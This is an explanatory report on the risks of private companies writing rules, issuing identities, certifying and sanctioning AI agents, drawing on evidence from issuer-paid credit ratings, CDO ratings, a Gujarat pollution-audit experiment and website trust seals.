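# Risks of private companies supplying the governance layer for AI agents

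## What the governance layer for AI agents consists of and who supplies it

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions, such as using software, sending messages or buying things, with little step-by-step human direction. The governance layer for AI agents is the set of shared rules, identities, permissions, records, certificates and sanctions that determine what agents may do and who is responsible for them. As of late 2026, private companies supply most of that layer, and some of them also sell agents, or sell audits and insurance to the firms that make agents. Other industries have much longer experience with private rule-setters, meaning companies or industry bodies whose rules others must in practice follow. Rating agencies grade bonds, auditing firms inspect garment factories, and a private non-profit corporation coordinates internet domain names. Their record is the best available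 evidence of how such arrangements succeed and fail.

Most agents now on the market run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), divides such an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans and proposes the next step. The harness is software that turns this output into an action and feeds the result back to the model. It can also hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold gives the model access to tools such as a browser or a company database. The cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the task ends, and Reid and colleagues do not count a system without that cycle as an agent.

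### The functions, seen through one purchase

Suppose a furniture maker wants an agent to find a supplier of hinges, agree a price and pay. The furniture maker will first want a test result or certificate showing that the agent works, and perhaps insurance in case it orders 40,000 hinges instead of 400. Somebody has to write the rules that set the technical format for requests between the two firms' software and the terms on which a marketplace admits agents. Somebody also has to give the agent an identity, so that the supplier can tell whose agent it is, and permissions that limit what it can spend. There has to be a record of what the agent did. If the two firms disagree about what the agent agreed to, someone must settle the dispute. If the agent's operator broke the rules, someone needs the power to impose a sanction, such as cancelling the agent's credentials or shutting it out of the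 marketplace.

Technical details in an agent's permissions can give a private company a lot of discretion. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl 2026), a paper from the Zurich company MolTrust, gives a sample permission record for a shopping agent. The agent may place orders at one shop's address but may not access the shop's administrative pages. Each transaction is capped at 250,000 USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. The agent may act at most 20 times an hour, between 8 am and 8 pm Zurich time, and only with counterparties whose trust score is 60 or higher. The permission expires after three months, and the record includes an address where a seller can check whether the issuer, in this case a bank, has withdrawn it early. The bank and its customer choose most of these limits, but MolTrust's registry computes the trust score, and the address for checking withdrawals is on MolTrust's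 own server. A company in that position can influence whom an agent trades with by changing the formula for the score. Kroehl acknowledges that one organisation runs the registry for now, and proposes a way for outsiders to check by recomputation whether the operator of a closed marketplace followed its own admission rules.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are promoting their own legal architecture. But Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, also found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents by April 2026.

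How much of this the furniture maker controls depends on where its agent operates. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that two interacting agents share. When one organisation runs every agent, it sets all the rules. When several organisations work under a shared framework, they agree on the rules or a mediating party, such as a marketplace operator, sets them. On the open internet there may be no common rules, so each side has to verify or distrust the other. Private rule-setters gain most of their power in the mediated case, because a firm that wants to trade has to accept the mediator's terms.

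Purchases like the hinge order are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026, report that companies mostly use agents internally, where staff can review the output, or give customer-facing agents very narrow tasks. Consumers have adopted open-ended agents faster because they do not need a compliance department's approval. Many of the rules for agents that trade with strangers are therefore being written before much of that trade exists.

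### Suppliers and their income

The table gives examples of suppliers for each function. Several companies could appear in more than one row.

| Function | Examples of suppliers | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Agentic AI Foundation, OpenID Foundation | Dues from member companies |
| Issuing identities | Microsoft (Entra Agent ID), HashiCorp (Vault) | Software subscriptions |
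| Granting permissions | Saviynt, Nvidia | Subscriptions; for Nvidia, mostly chip sales |
| Keeping records | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft | Charges for cloud use and storage |
| Testing and certifying | Schellman, BSI | Fees from the company seeking the certificate |
| Insuring | Munich Re | Premiums |
| Settling disputes | Visa, Mastercard | Fees on card transactions |
| Imposing sanctions | Card networks, cloud platforms, marketplaces | No separate charge; the main business covers the cost |

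The foundations in the first row look after protocols, which are the agreed formats for communication between programs. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how agents connect to tools and data. A companion standard, the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), covers how agents communicate with each other. According to Otsuka and colleagues, MCP leaves identity out of its scope by design, and A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. OAuth 2.0, the standard people already use to let one website act for them on another, can handle a single delegation. But if the furniture maker's agent delegates the price negotiation to a second agent, which then delegates it to a third, no deployed standard lets the hinge supplier verify the whole chain.

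Vendors sell products to fill these gaps. Saviynt manages the accounts of people and machines in one system, while HashiCorp's Vault issues short-lived credentials to running software. Vouched has extended the checks that banks run on customers to cover agents. Otsuka and colleagues found that these products use incompatible credential formats and different roots of trust, so an identity from one vendor may be useless to a trading partner who bought from another. Every vendor has a commercial reason to want its own format to become the standard.

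Nvidia's interest is less direct. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform, launched in September 2026, that combines software controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring. Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that agents run on, so it gains from anything that makes companies comfortable running more agents. This gives it a reason to make the controls work, but also a reason to prefer controls that let an agent keep running over controls that indicate the customer should not use one.

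Card payments already have a working dispute system. A cardholder who objects to a charge complains to the bank that issued the card, which sends the claim to the seller's bank. If the two banks cannot agree, the card network decides the case under its own rulebook. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes for purchases by AI agents, and their existing rulebooks give them a head start over anyone who would have to build a tribunal from nothing. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes building such a tribunal. In this NetX Foundation design, separate branches would write the rules for a task, carry it out and judge the result, and an offender would forfeit tokens it had deposited in advance. The design runs on NetX's own blockchain and token, and the paper's case study is a worked illustration rather than a live deployment.

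Most of the money in the table comes from companies that make or deploy agents, the same companies the layer is supposed to restrain. The hinge supplier relies on the identity and the certificate but pays for neither. Some parties that rely on the layer do pay for it. Sellers bear most of the cost of card payments, and websites pay HUMAN Security to help them tell authorised agents from malicious bots.

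### Audit, certification and accreditation

An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for such work, classifies checks by the checker's relation to what is being examined. In a first-party check, the supplier examines its own product, as when the company that built the purchasing agent runs the tests and publishes the results. In a second-party check, someone with a user's interest in the product examines it, as when the furniture maker tries the agent on last year's orders before signing a contract. In a third-party check, the examiner is an organisation that is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product. This definition does not cover payment, and the company under examination usually chooses and pays the third-party auditor, an arrangement known as issuer-pays.

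Certification is a formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a written standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures, including its policies, risk assessments and division of responsibilities. A firm can meet that standard and still sell an agent that makes large mistaken purchases. Certifying the agent itself is harder. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, and that changing an agent's instructions or tools after enrolment alters its behaviour. Unless someone keeps testing the agent, its certificate therefore covers only one configuration on the dates of the test.

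Accreditation is the approval of a certifier, ideally by a body with no stake in the certifier's business. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, for instance, examines whether a certification firm is competent and impartial, and the firm then examines its clients. EU law requires national accreditation bodies to operate on a not-for-profit basis and forbids them to compete with the certifiers they approve, whereas in the United States several accreditation bodies compete with one another for business. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not certify anyone.

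In the conventional arrangement, separate organisations write the standard, certify against it and accredit the certifiers. A private scheme can combine these roles. A company may write a standard, approve the auditors who apply it and sell other products or services to the clients who pass. The insurance start-up behind AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, combines several of these roles. A vendor-run accountability scheme is one in which a firm that sells agents, or sells services to agent makers, runs the arrangement for checking agents and answering for their harms. A buyer who reads "accredited auditor" on such a scheme's website has to find out who accredited the auditor.

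### The case for private supply

There are good reasons to let companies do this work. One is that even a mediocre commercial identity product is better than what most organisations do now. Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, according to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues. The others run agents on shared access keys or human employees' credentials. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also describes people giving agents their passwords, after which no one can tell whether the person or the agent made a given transaction.

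Companies also move faster. NIST staff published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, and in August the agency still described its practical guidance as a plan. Meanwhile, vendors were already selling agent registries and credentials, and the maintainers of MCP issued a new revision of the protocol in July. Engineers who run these systems are also the first to see how they break. NIST based its August post on public comments and conversations with companies in the field. The standards it pointed readers to, including OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE (a method for giving running software a verifiable identity), came from industry and technical communities.

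Public rules are also difficult to apply across national borders. Otsuka and colleagues compared five jurisdictions and concluded that an agent complying with the EU's transparency rules might violate China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. By contrast, the furniture maker in one country and the hinge supplier in another can start using the same protocol immediately, and a card network's contracts already bind banks in both places. Unlike a civil servant, an insurer also loses its own money when it misjudges a risk.

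These are strong arguments for letting companies build the technical parts, but weaker ones for letting them judge and punish. Knowing how agents fail helps a company write a test, but it does not make the company willing to publish a bad result about its own customer. Reid and colleagues also identify coordination gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, so private supply is limited even where everyone involved means well.

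### What governments have put in place

On 22 January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. The framework advises organisations to do four things: choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data; set checkpoints at which a human must approve; test agents and control what services they can reach; and inform and train users. For the purchasing agent, this would mean, among other things, a spending level above which a person signs off.

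Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Suppliers do not always make clear that it is voluntary. Kroehl, for example, writes that the framework "requires" each agent to carry a verifiable digital identity, which MolTrust provides. The ministry's announcement quotes the co-chief executive of Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, welcoming the framework as a foundation for "AI agent assurance". Voluntary public guidance can create a market for private companies that check AI agents without specifying who should check those companies.

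IMDA said at the launch that it was developing guidelines for testing agents, and it invited companies to submit case studies. The framework has since gained recognition abroad, where Reid and colleagues list it among the reputable guides for organisations that run agents.

The American effort is explicitly industry-led. On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards and supporting US leadership in international standards bodies, fostering open-source protocols, and funding research on agent security and identity. NIST reasoned that without common formats and confidence in agents, innovators would face a fragmented market and slow adoption. NIST's *AI Agent Standards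 Initiative* page (2026) adds that the agency develops security evaluations partly for "consumer comparison". If those appear in usable form, buyers will be able to check private certificates against a public benchmark.

NIST's output on identity has so far been preparatory. The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), described a possible project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents and asked for comments by 2 April. The August post on bad habits followed, and then a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. Much of the expertise NIST can call on belongs to interested parties. In a response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described its members as practitioners from large technology companies, financial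 institutions and security vendors, along with independent researchers.

Alongside the Initiative, federal agencies have produced more concrete material on security. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In November NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announced draft terminology for attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. These documents use the term "super intelligence" because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "AI" with it, according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. At the end of that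 month technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves, according to Leong (2026), *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*.

So the furniture maker can find public advice in both countries on how to run its agent. For a binding identity, a certificate or a ruling on a disputed order, it will mostly have to go to a company that has customers to keep and often other products to sell. This doesn't prove that the company will behave badly, since many firms depend on being trusted for their business. Evidence is needed to establish when a supplier's business interest changes the rules it writes or the findings it reports.

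## How payment by the party being judged distorts the judgement

Under the issuer-pays model, a company pays for its own certificate and wants a favourable one, and the certifier wants to keep the customer. The certifier also needs buyers to trust its certificates, because companies won't pay for certificates that buyers ignore. Its honesty depends largely on whether keeping the customer or keeping buyers' trust is worth more money.

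### When honesty pays

Let f be the extra income a rater gets from one lenient rating, p the probability that someone exposes the leniency, and V the value of the future business the rater would then lose. A rater that cares only about money stays honest if

p × V > f

The numbers in the table are invented. In the first row, a lenient rating brings in $1 million and carries a 2% chance of losing $40 million. The expected loss is $0.8 million, so the lenient rating is profitable on average.

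| Case | f | p | V | p × V | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1m | 2% | $40m | $0.8m | Leniency |
| Someone rechecks the ratings | $1m | 5% | $40m | $2.0m | Honesty |
| The rater has more business to lose | $1m | 2% | $80m | $1.6m | Honesty |
| A rival takes half the future business | $1m | 2% | $20m | $0.4m | Leniency |
| Rechecks, but exposure takes ten years | $1m | 5% | $18.5m | $0.9m | Leniency |

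With f at $1 million and V at $40 million, the rater starts rating honestly once p exceeds 2.5%. The last row shows how delay can make a good inspection system ineffective, because at a discount rate of 8% a year, a loss of $40 million ten years from now is equivalent to a loss of only $18.5 million today.

A rater can also lose its reputation only once. If it issues 20 lenient ratings, each with an independent 2% chance of exposure, it earns an extra $20 million. The chance that at least one is exposed is about 33%, so the expected loss is $13.3 million. A rater that has already been lenient therefore has less reason to stop. The inequality also treats the firm as one decision-maker, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's fees may have left before anyone finds out.

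### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D for borrowers in default. The agencies at first charged investors for ratings, and this business depended on customers not sharing them. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the economist Lawrence White's observation that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. By 2008, S&P was charging corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the bond's value for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500. The fee on a $500 million bond could reach $212,500.

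Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of the change. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the higher ratings. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the rise. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut the borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save it $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher grade.

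*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), however, interprets the same rise in ratings as a sign of better information, because an issuer with a contract has more reason to share private figures with the agency. It reports that the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and that those agencies' default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Both accounts may be partly right, since payment by the issuer can give the agency better data and also lead it to interpret that data more favourably. The rise was concentrated in high-fee bonds, which fits the conflict of interest better, but large issuers may also have had more private information to share.

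### Why competition can make ratings worse

Regulators long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. The trouble is that investors want accuracy, but issuers choose which agencies to hire.

Becker and Milbourn studied how ratings changed as Fitch, for decades a minor agency, grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, and it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Using data from 1995 to 2006, they checked whether ratings by Moody's and S&P changed more where Fitch had gained more market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with an average rise of 0.19 notches in firms' ratings, equivalent to about one firm in five moving up a notch, such as from A− to A. The effect shrank to about one firm in nine when they compared each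 firm with itself over time, and to one in 17 for individual bonds.

The ratings also became less useful for telling safe firms from risky ones. In one of Becker and Milbourn's specifications, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P graded speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it graded safer. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn's explanation is that Moody's and S&P had less to gain from protecting their reputations when a third agency was taking part of the future business.

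This result is disputed, and the evidence that competition between raters affects ratings is weaker than the evidence that who pays affects them. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the effect with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn had also included industry controls and tried an alternative estimate based on Fitch's 1995 market shares, so the dispute is over whether such methods adequately account for differences between industries.

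Competition can also do damage when an issuer can hide a rating it dislikes. This barely applies to American corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P publish ratings of nearly all of them whether or not the issuer pays. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market where issuers can hide ratings. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency receives an imperfect signal of which it is and proposes a rating, and the issuer then decides whether to pay for its publication. Some investors account for the agency's incentives, while others, whom Bolton and colleagues call trusting, take the rating at face value. They suggest pension fund managers as an example of trusting investors, since their pay depends little on how the investment turns out. If an investment with a good rating defaults, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency inflates the rating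 when the fee outweighs the expected damage to its reputation.

Adding a second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating, even if both agencies are honest. If each agency is right 80% of the time (another invented figure) and their mistakes are independent, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a favourable report from a single agency. The chance of at least one favourable report rises to 36% with two agencies and 49% with three. The issuer then buys the favourable report and shows trusting investors only that one.

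Bolton and colleagues found that two rating agencies served the market worse than one over a broad range of assumptions. In a two-period version of the model, where an agency's future profits depend on its record, this held for every parameter value they considered. The model also predicts more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are rarer, and for issuers that bring large or repeat business. It doesn't show that competition between advisers is always harmful, since in an earlier model by the same three economists, competition between banks that recommend their own products made overselling less attractive.

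In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies under which issuers pay upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop around, so Bolton and colleagues would also make every requested rating public. They warn that an agency sure of its money may put less work into its models, so someone would have to oversee its methods.

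### Structured finance before 2008

Issuers could shop for ratings in structured finance, the business of pooling loans and selling claims on the pool. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is one such pool. Investors buy slices of it, called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order, and the AAA tranche loses money last. The arranging bank wants as much of the pool as possible rated AAA because AAA notes sell at a higher price. Outsiders lacked the data to rate these products uninvited, as Becker and Milbourn point out, so an issuer could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information. Banks could also run the agencies' rating software before asking for a rating.

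*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one major agency's records on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare the share of each deal that the agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The agency had adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases, and on average the adjustments put another 12.1% of the deal into the AAA tranche. For the fifth of deals that did worst in the model, the model supported a AAA share of 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 percentage points, while for the best fifth it added essentially nothing.

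Griffin and Tang tested several features the model missed that might have justified these adjustments, including the manager's experience and protections such as insurance, but none explained the pattern. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met the agency's own default standard for AAA. If the agency had followed its model and its standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB, close to the bottom of the range that cautious investors may hold. Griffin and Tang estimated the difference in value at about $86 billion for the whole sample.

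*Rating Shopping or Catering?* links the adjustments to competition between agencies, which adjusted upwards when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. Investors paid a premium for AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P, yet those tranches defaulted more often than tranches with one rating. Issuers simply choosing the most favourable rating would not explain that result, since an issuer with only one good rating would publish only that one. The result fits better with agencies matching each other's leniency to keep the work.

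In mid-2007 Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds and then thousands of mortgage-related securities. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, links these downgrades to the collapse of the markets for the securities. The subcommittee, which reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents from the two companies, listed among the causes of the bad ratings the drive for market share and pressure from investment banks, but also inaccurate models and too few staff and resources.

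The official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, similarly found that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on credit rating agencies, and that financial institutions and the agencies had too often let mathematical models replace judgement. It called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" (quoted in Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*).

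The best-known evidence is a message from April 2007 in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". It deserves less weight than the rating data, since Griffin and Tang note that federal examiners went through more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones.

S&P agreed only in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's settled similar claims in 2017, a decade after the downgrades began, for about $864 million, or roughly 38% of its revenue in 2007 alone. Both agencies kept their leading positions, partly because financial rules had long required investors to use ratings, so they lost far less than the value of their future business. The payment model also survived, and Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis,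 had done little to change it.

### Reputation, investors and bad models

Reputation does restrain raters in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. They also cite a study finding that S&P's entry as a second agency beside A.M. Best made insurers' ratings more informative. Stock analysts also seem to forecast better under competition, but the investors who use their forecasts pay for them indirectly, and everyone can check a forecast within months, whereas a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years.

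Charging investors instead of issuers would create other conflicts of interest. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* observes that an investor who already holds a bond may not want it downgraded. Agencies would also have to withhold ratings from people who hadn't paid, which photocopying made harder. Small investors might then see no ratings at all. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) accepts that issuer-pays encourages inflated ratings but denies that removing it would by itself make them accurate.

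The agencies' defence was that they had made honest mistakes. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* reports that S&P regretted that, "like many others", it had not foreseen the speed and extent of the housing downturn. This defence is partly right, because almost everyone's models underestimated how many mortgages could default together, and some lenders passed on fraudulent loan data. Even an agency with no conflict of interest would have got many of these ratings wrong.

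But bad models don't explain why staff so often adjusted the results upwards, or why the unadjusted results were more accurate than the published ratings. They also don't explain a pattern of errors that a study in Review of Finance found across the whole bond market, where agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of bond was earning them the most at the time. None of these studies deliberately varied how the raters were paid. The best evidence from a study that did comes from factory inspections in India.

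### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in its water and air. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the state regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit and doing the work properly cost up to 40,000 rupees.

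Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old system. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
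- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same spots.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

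Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, including 73% with readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the recheck, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

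Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and within-firm comparisons showed higher reported pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the recheck.

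Pollution itself also fell. Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit barely moved, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It seldom closed a factory for slightly exceeding a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also contributed to the estimate, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

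The reform changed every term of the inequality. Random assignment and flat pay removed most of f, since an auditor could no longer win future work from the factory with a lenient report. Rechecks raised p. Better pay gave an auditor more to lose if the regulator dropped it. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part contributed, because random assignment, flat pay and rechecks were introduced together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to see whether auditors and recheckers would start to collude.

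### From factories to software agents

No comparable experiment exists for AI agents, but the same incentive applies, since agent developers also tend to choose and pay whoever certifies them. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. Agents resemble CDOs more than corporate bonds in that an outsider usually can't examine an agent's instructions and records without the developer's help. A developer can therefore suppress a bad result by ending the engagement.

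Rechecking is harder to transfer to AI agents. Everyone in Gujarat agreed on how and where to measure dust, but an agent's behaviour varies from run to run and from update to update. Suppose a purchasing agent exceeds its spending limit in 2% of test runs. An honest auditor who tests it 100 times has about a 13% chance of seeing no violations, and an equally honest rechecker who also tests it 100 times has about a 14% chance of seeing four or more. One such disagreement doesn't prove that the auditor is biased. Recheckers would need a preserved copy of the tested version, and they would have to compare many of an auditor's results before accusing the auditor of bias. Duflo and colleagues similarly based accuracy pay on an average over nine pollutants.

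Rerunning a software test can be much cheaper than sending engineers to a factory, and a checker with ordinary customer access can test the live product unannounced. Unannounced testing matters because a developer could give the auditor a more cautious version than the one it sells. Similarly, Gujarat's factories knew the audit dates in advance and could switch on their pollution controls for the day.

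The hardest condition to reproduce may be a regulator with the power to require audits. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and 42 firms were available in the experiment's first year. It also needs clients who can't opt out. Gujarat's factories faced closure if they filed no audit, yet about 30% of those in the study failed to submit one in a given year. A developer seeking a voluntary certificate for its agent can pick a scheme that lets it choose its own auditor.

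## How certificates lose their meaning between client, auditor and buyer

A company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor, decides which of its products the auditor will examine, and prepares the evidence. The auditor tests a sample and writes a report. In many schemes, an accreditor periodically reviews the auditor's work. The buyer sees a badge on the company's website and usually doesn't read the report. Each party assumes that someone earlier in the chain did careful work, and the buyer is least able to check.

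### From scope to badge

Suppose the developer of the furniture maker's purchasing agent wants a security certificate. The developer first chooses what the audit will cover. It might include the customer database and leave out the tool that sends payments, which the furniture maker cares about most. The audit report will state this scope, but the badge looks the same either way. Standards for agents, including AIUC-1, therefore need rules about what a client may leave out.

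Next the developer collects evidence, such as written policies, access logs and test results. An auditor can ask for more, but only for records it knows about. Clients who know the date of an inspection can also prepare for it, as a French breast implant manufacturer did when it hid its cheap industrial silicone before inspectors arrived.

The developer then asks audit firms for quotes. One wants six weeks and plans to test the payment tool. Another promises a report in ten days and mentions that its clients always pass. Choosing the second firm because it is more likely to give a favourable result is auditor shopping. In structured finance, issuers could learn what rating to expect before committing to an agency. A company seeking a certificate may need to know only that an audit firm has a reputation for leniency, in which case there is no unfavourable report for a buyer to discover.

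Even a careful auditor checks only a sample. Suppose the developer's staff changed the agent's permissions 2,000 times last year and skipped the required approval in 5% of cases. An auditor who looks at 25 changes has a 28% chance of finding none of the skipped approvals. An accreditor, if there is one, mostly reviews the auditor's files. It can spot missing tests, but a file of invented tests may look complete.

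At the furniture maker, the employee who approves suppliers has a form with a box for the certificate. Reading the report would take an afternoon, and the employee won't personally lose money if the agent goes wrong. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jackson Lewis, warns companies against treating security reports as a box to tick.

Over time, these habits can lead a scheme to serve the firms it certifies instead of the people who rely on its certificates. This drift is called certification capture, and it can happen without bribery. Clients complain when an auditor is slow or strict, and they can take their business elsewhere, but buyers who never open the report don't complain that it is too lenient. A scheme that responds to the complaints it receives will gradually shorten its tests and loosen its rules on scope.

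### Why a lax seal attracts the wrong applicants

Dubious companies gain more from a certificate than reputable ones, which gain little because customers already trust them. Careful checks may deter dubious companies from applying, because they expect to fail. But if the certifier barely checks, the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to buy a certificate, a problem economists call adverse selection.

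A seal can be worse than useless if untrustworthy sites are more likely to apply for it and the certifier rejects too few of them. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 websites, 500 are untrustworthy. A quarter of the untrustworthy sites apply for a seal, compared with a tenth of the trustworthy ones. If the certifier accepts everyone, 125 untrustworthy and 950 trustworthy sites get the seal. That makes 11.6% of certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 5% of all sites, so a visitor should trust a site less on seeing the seal. The certifier would have to reject 60% of the untrustworthy applicants to bring the figure down to 5%. Rejecting 80% would cut it to 2.6%.

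Something like this happened with TRUSTe, an organisation that began licensing privacy seals to websites in 1997. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman looked up the safety ratings that a company called SiteAdvisor gave more than half a million websites. SiteAdvisor's software signed up at each site with a new email address to see how much spam followed, and checked downloaded programs for spyware. In the 2006 data, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of the others. Those figures imply that an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to carry the seal.

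Owners of sites that sell things or collect personal details have more opportunity to misbehave than owners of simple information pages, and they are also more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and certified sites still did worse. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned whether a site published a privacy policy and followed it, so a site could honestly pass one test and fail the other. Few visitors would have drawn that distinction, though, and sites certified by BBBOnline, a rival seal with stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average on the same measure.

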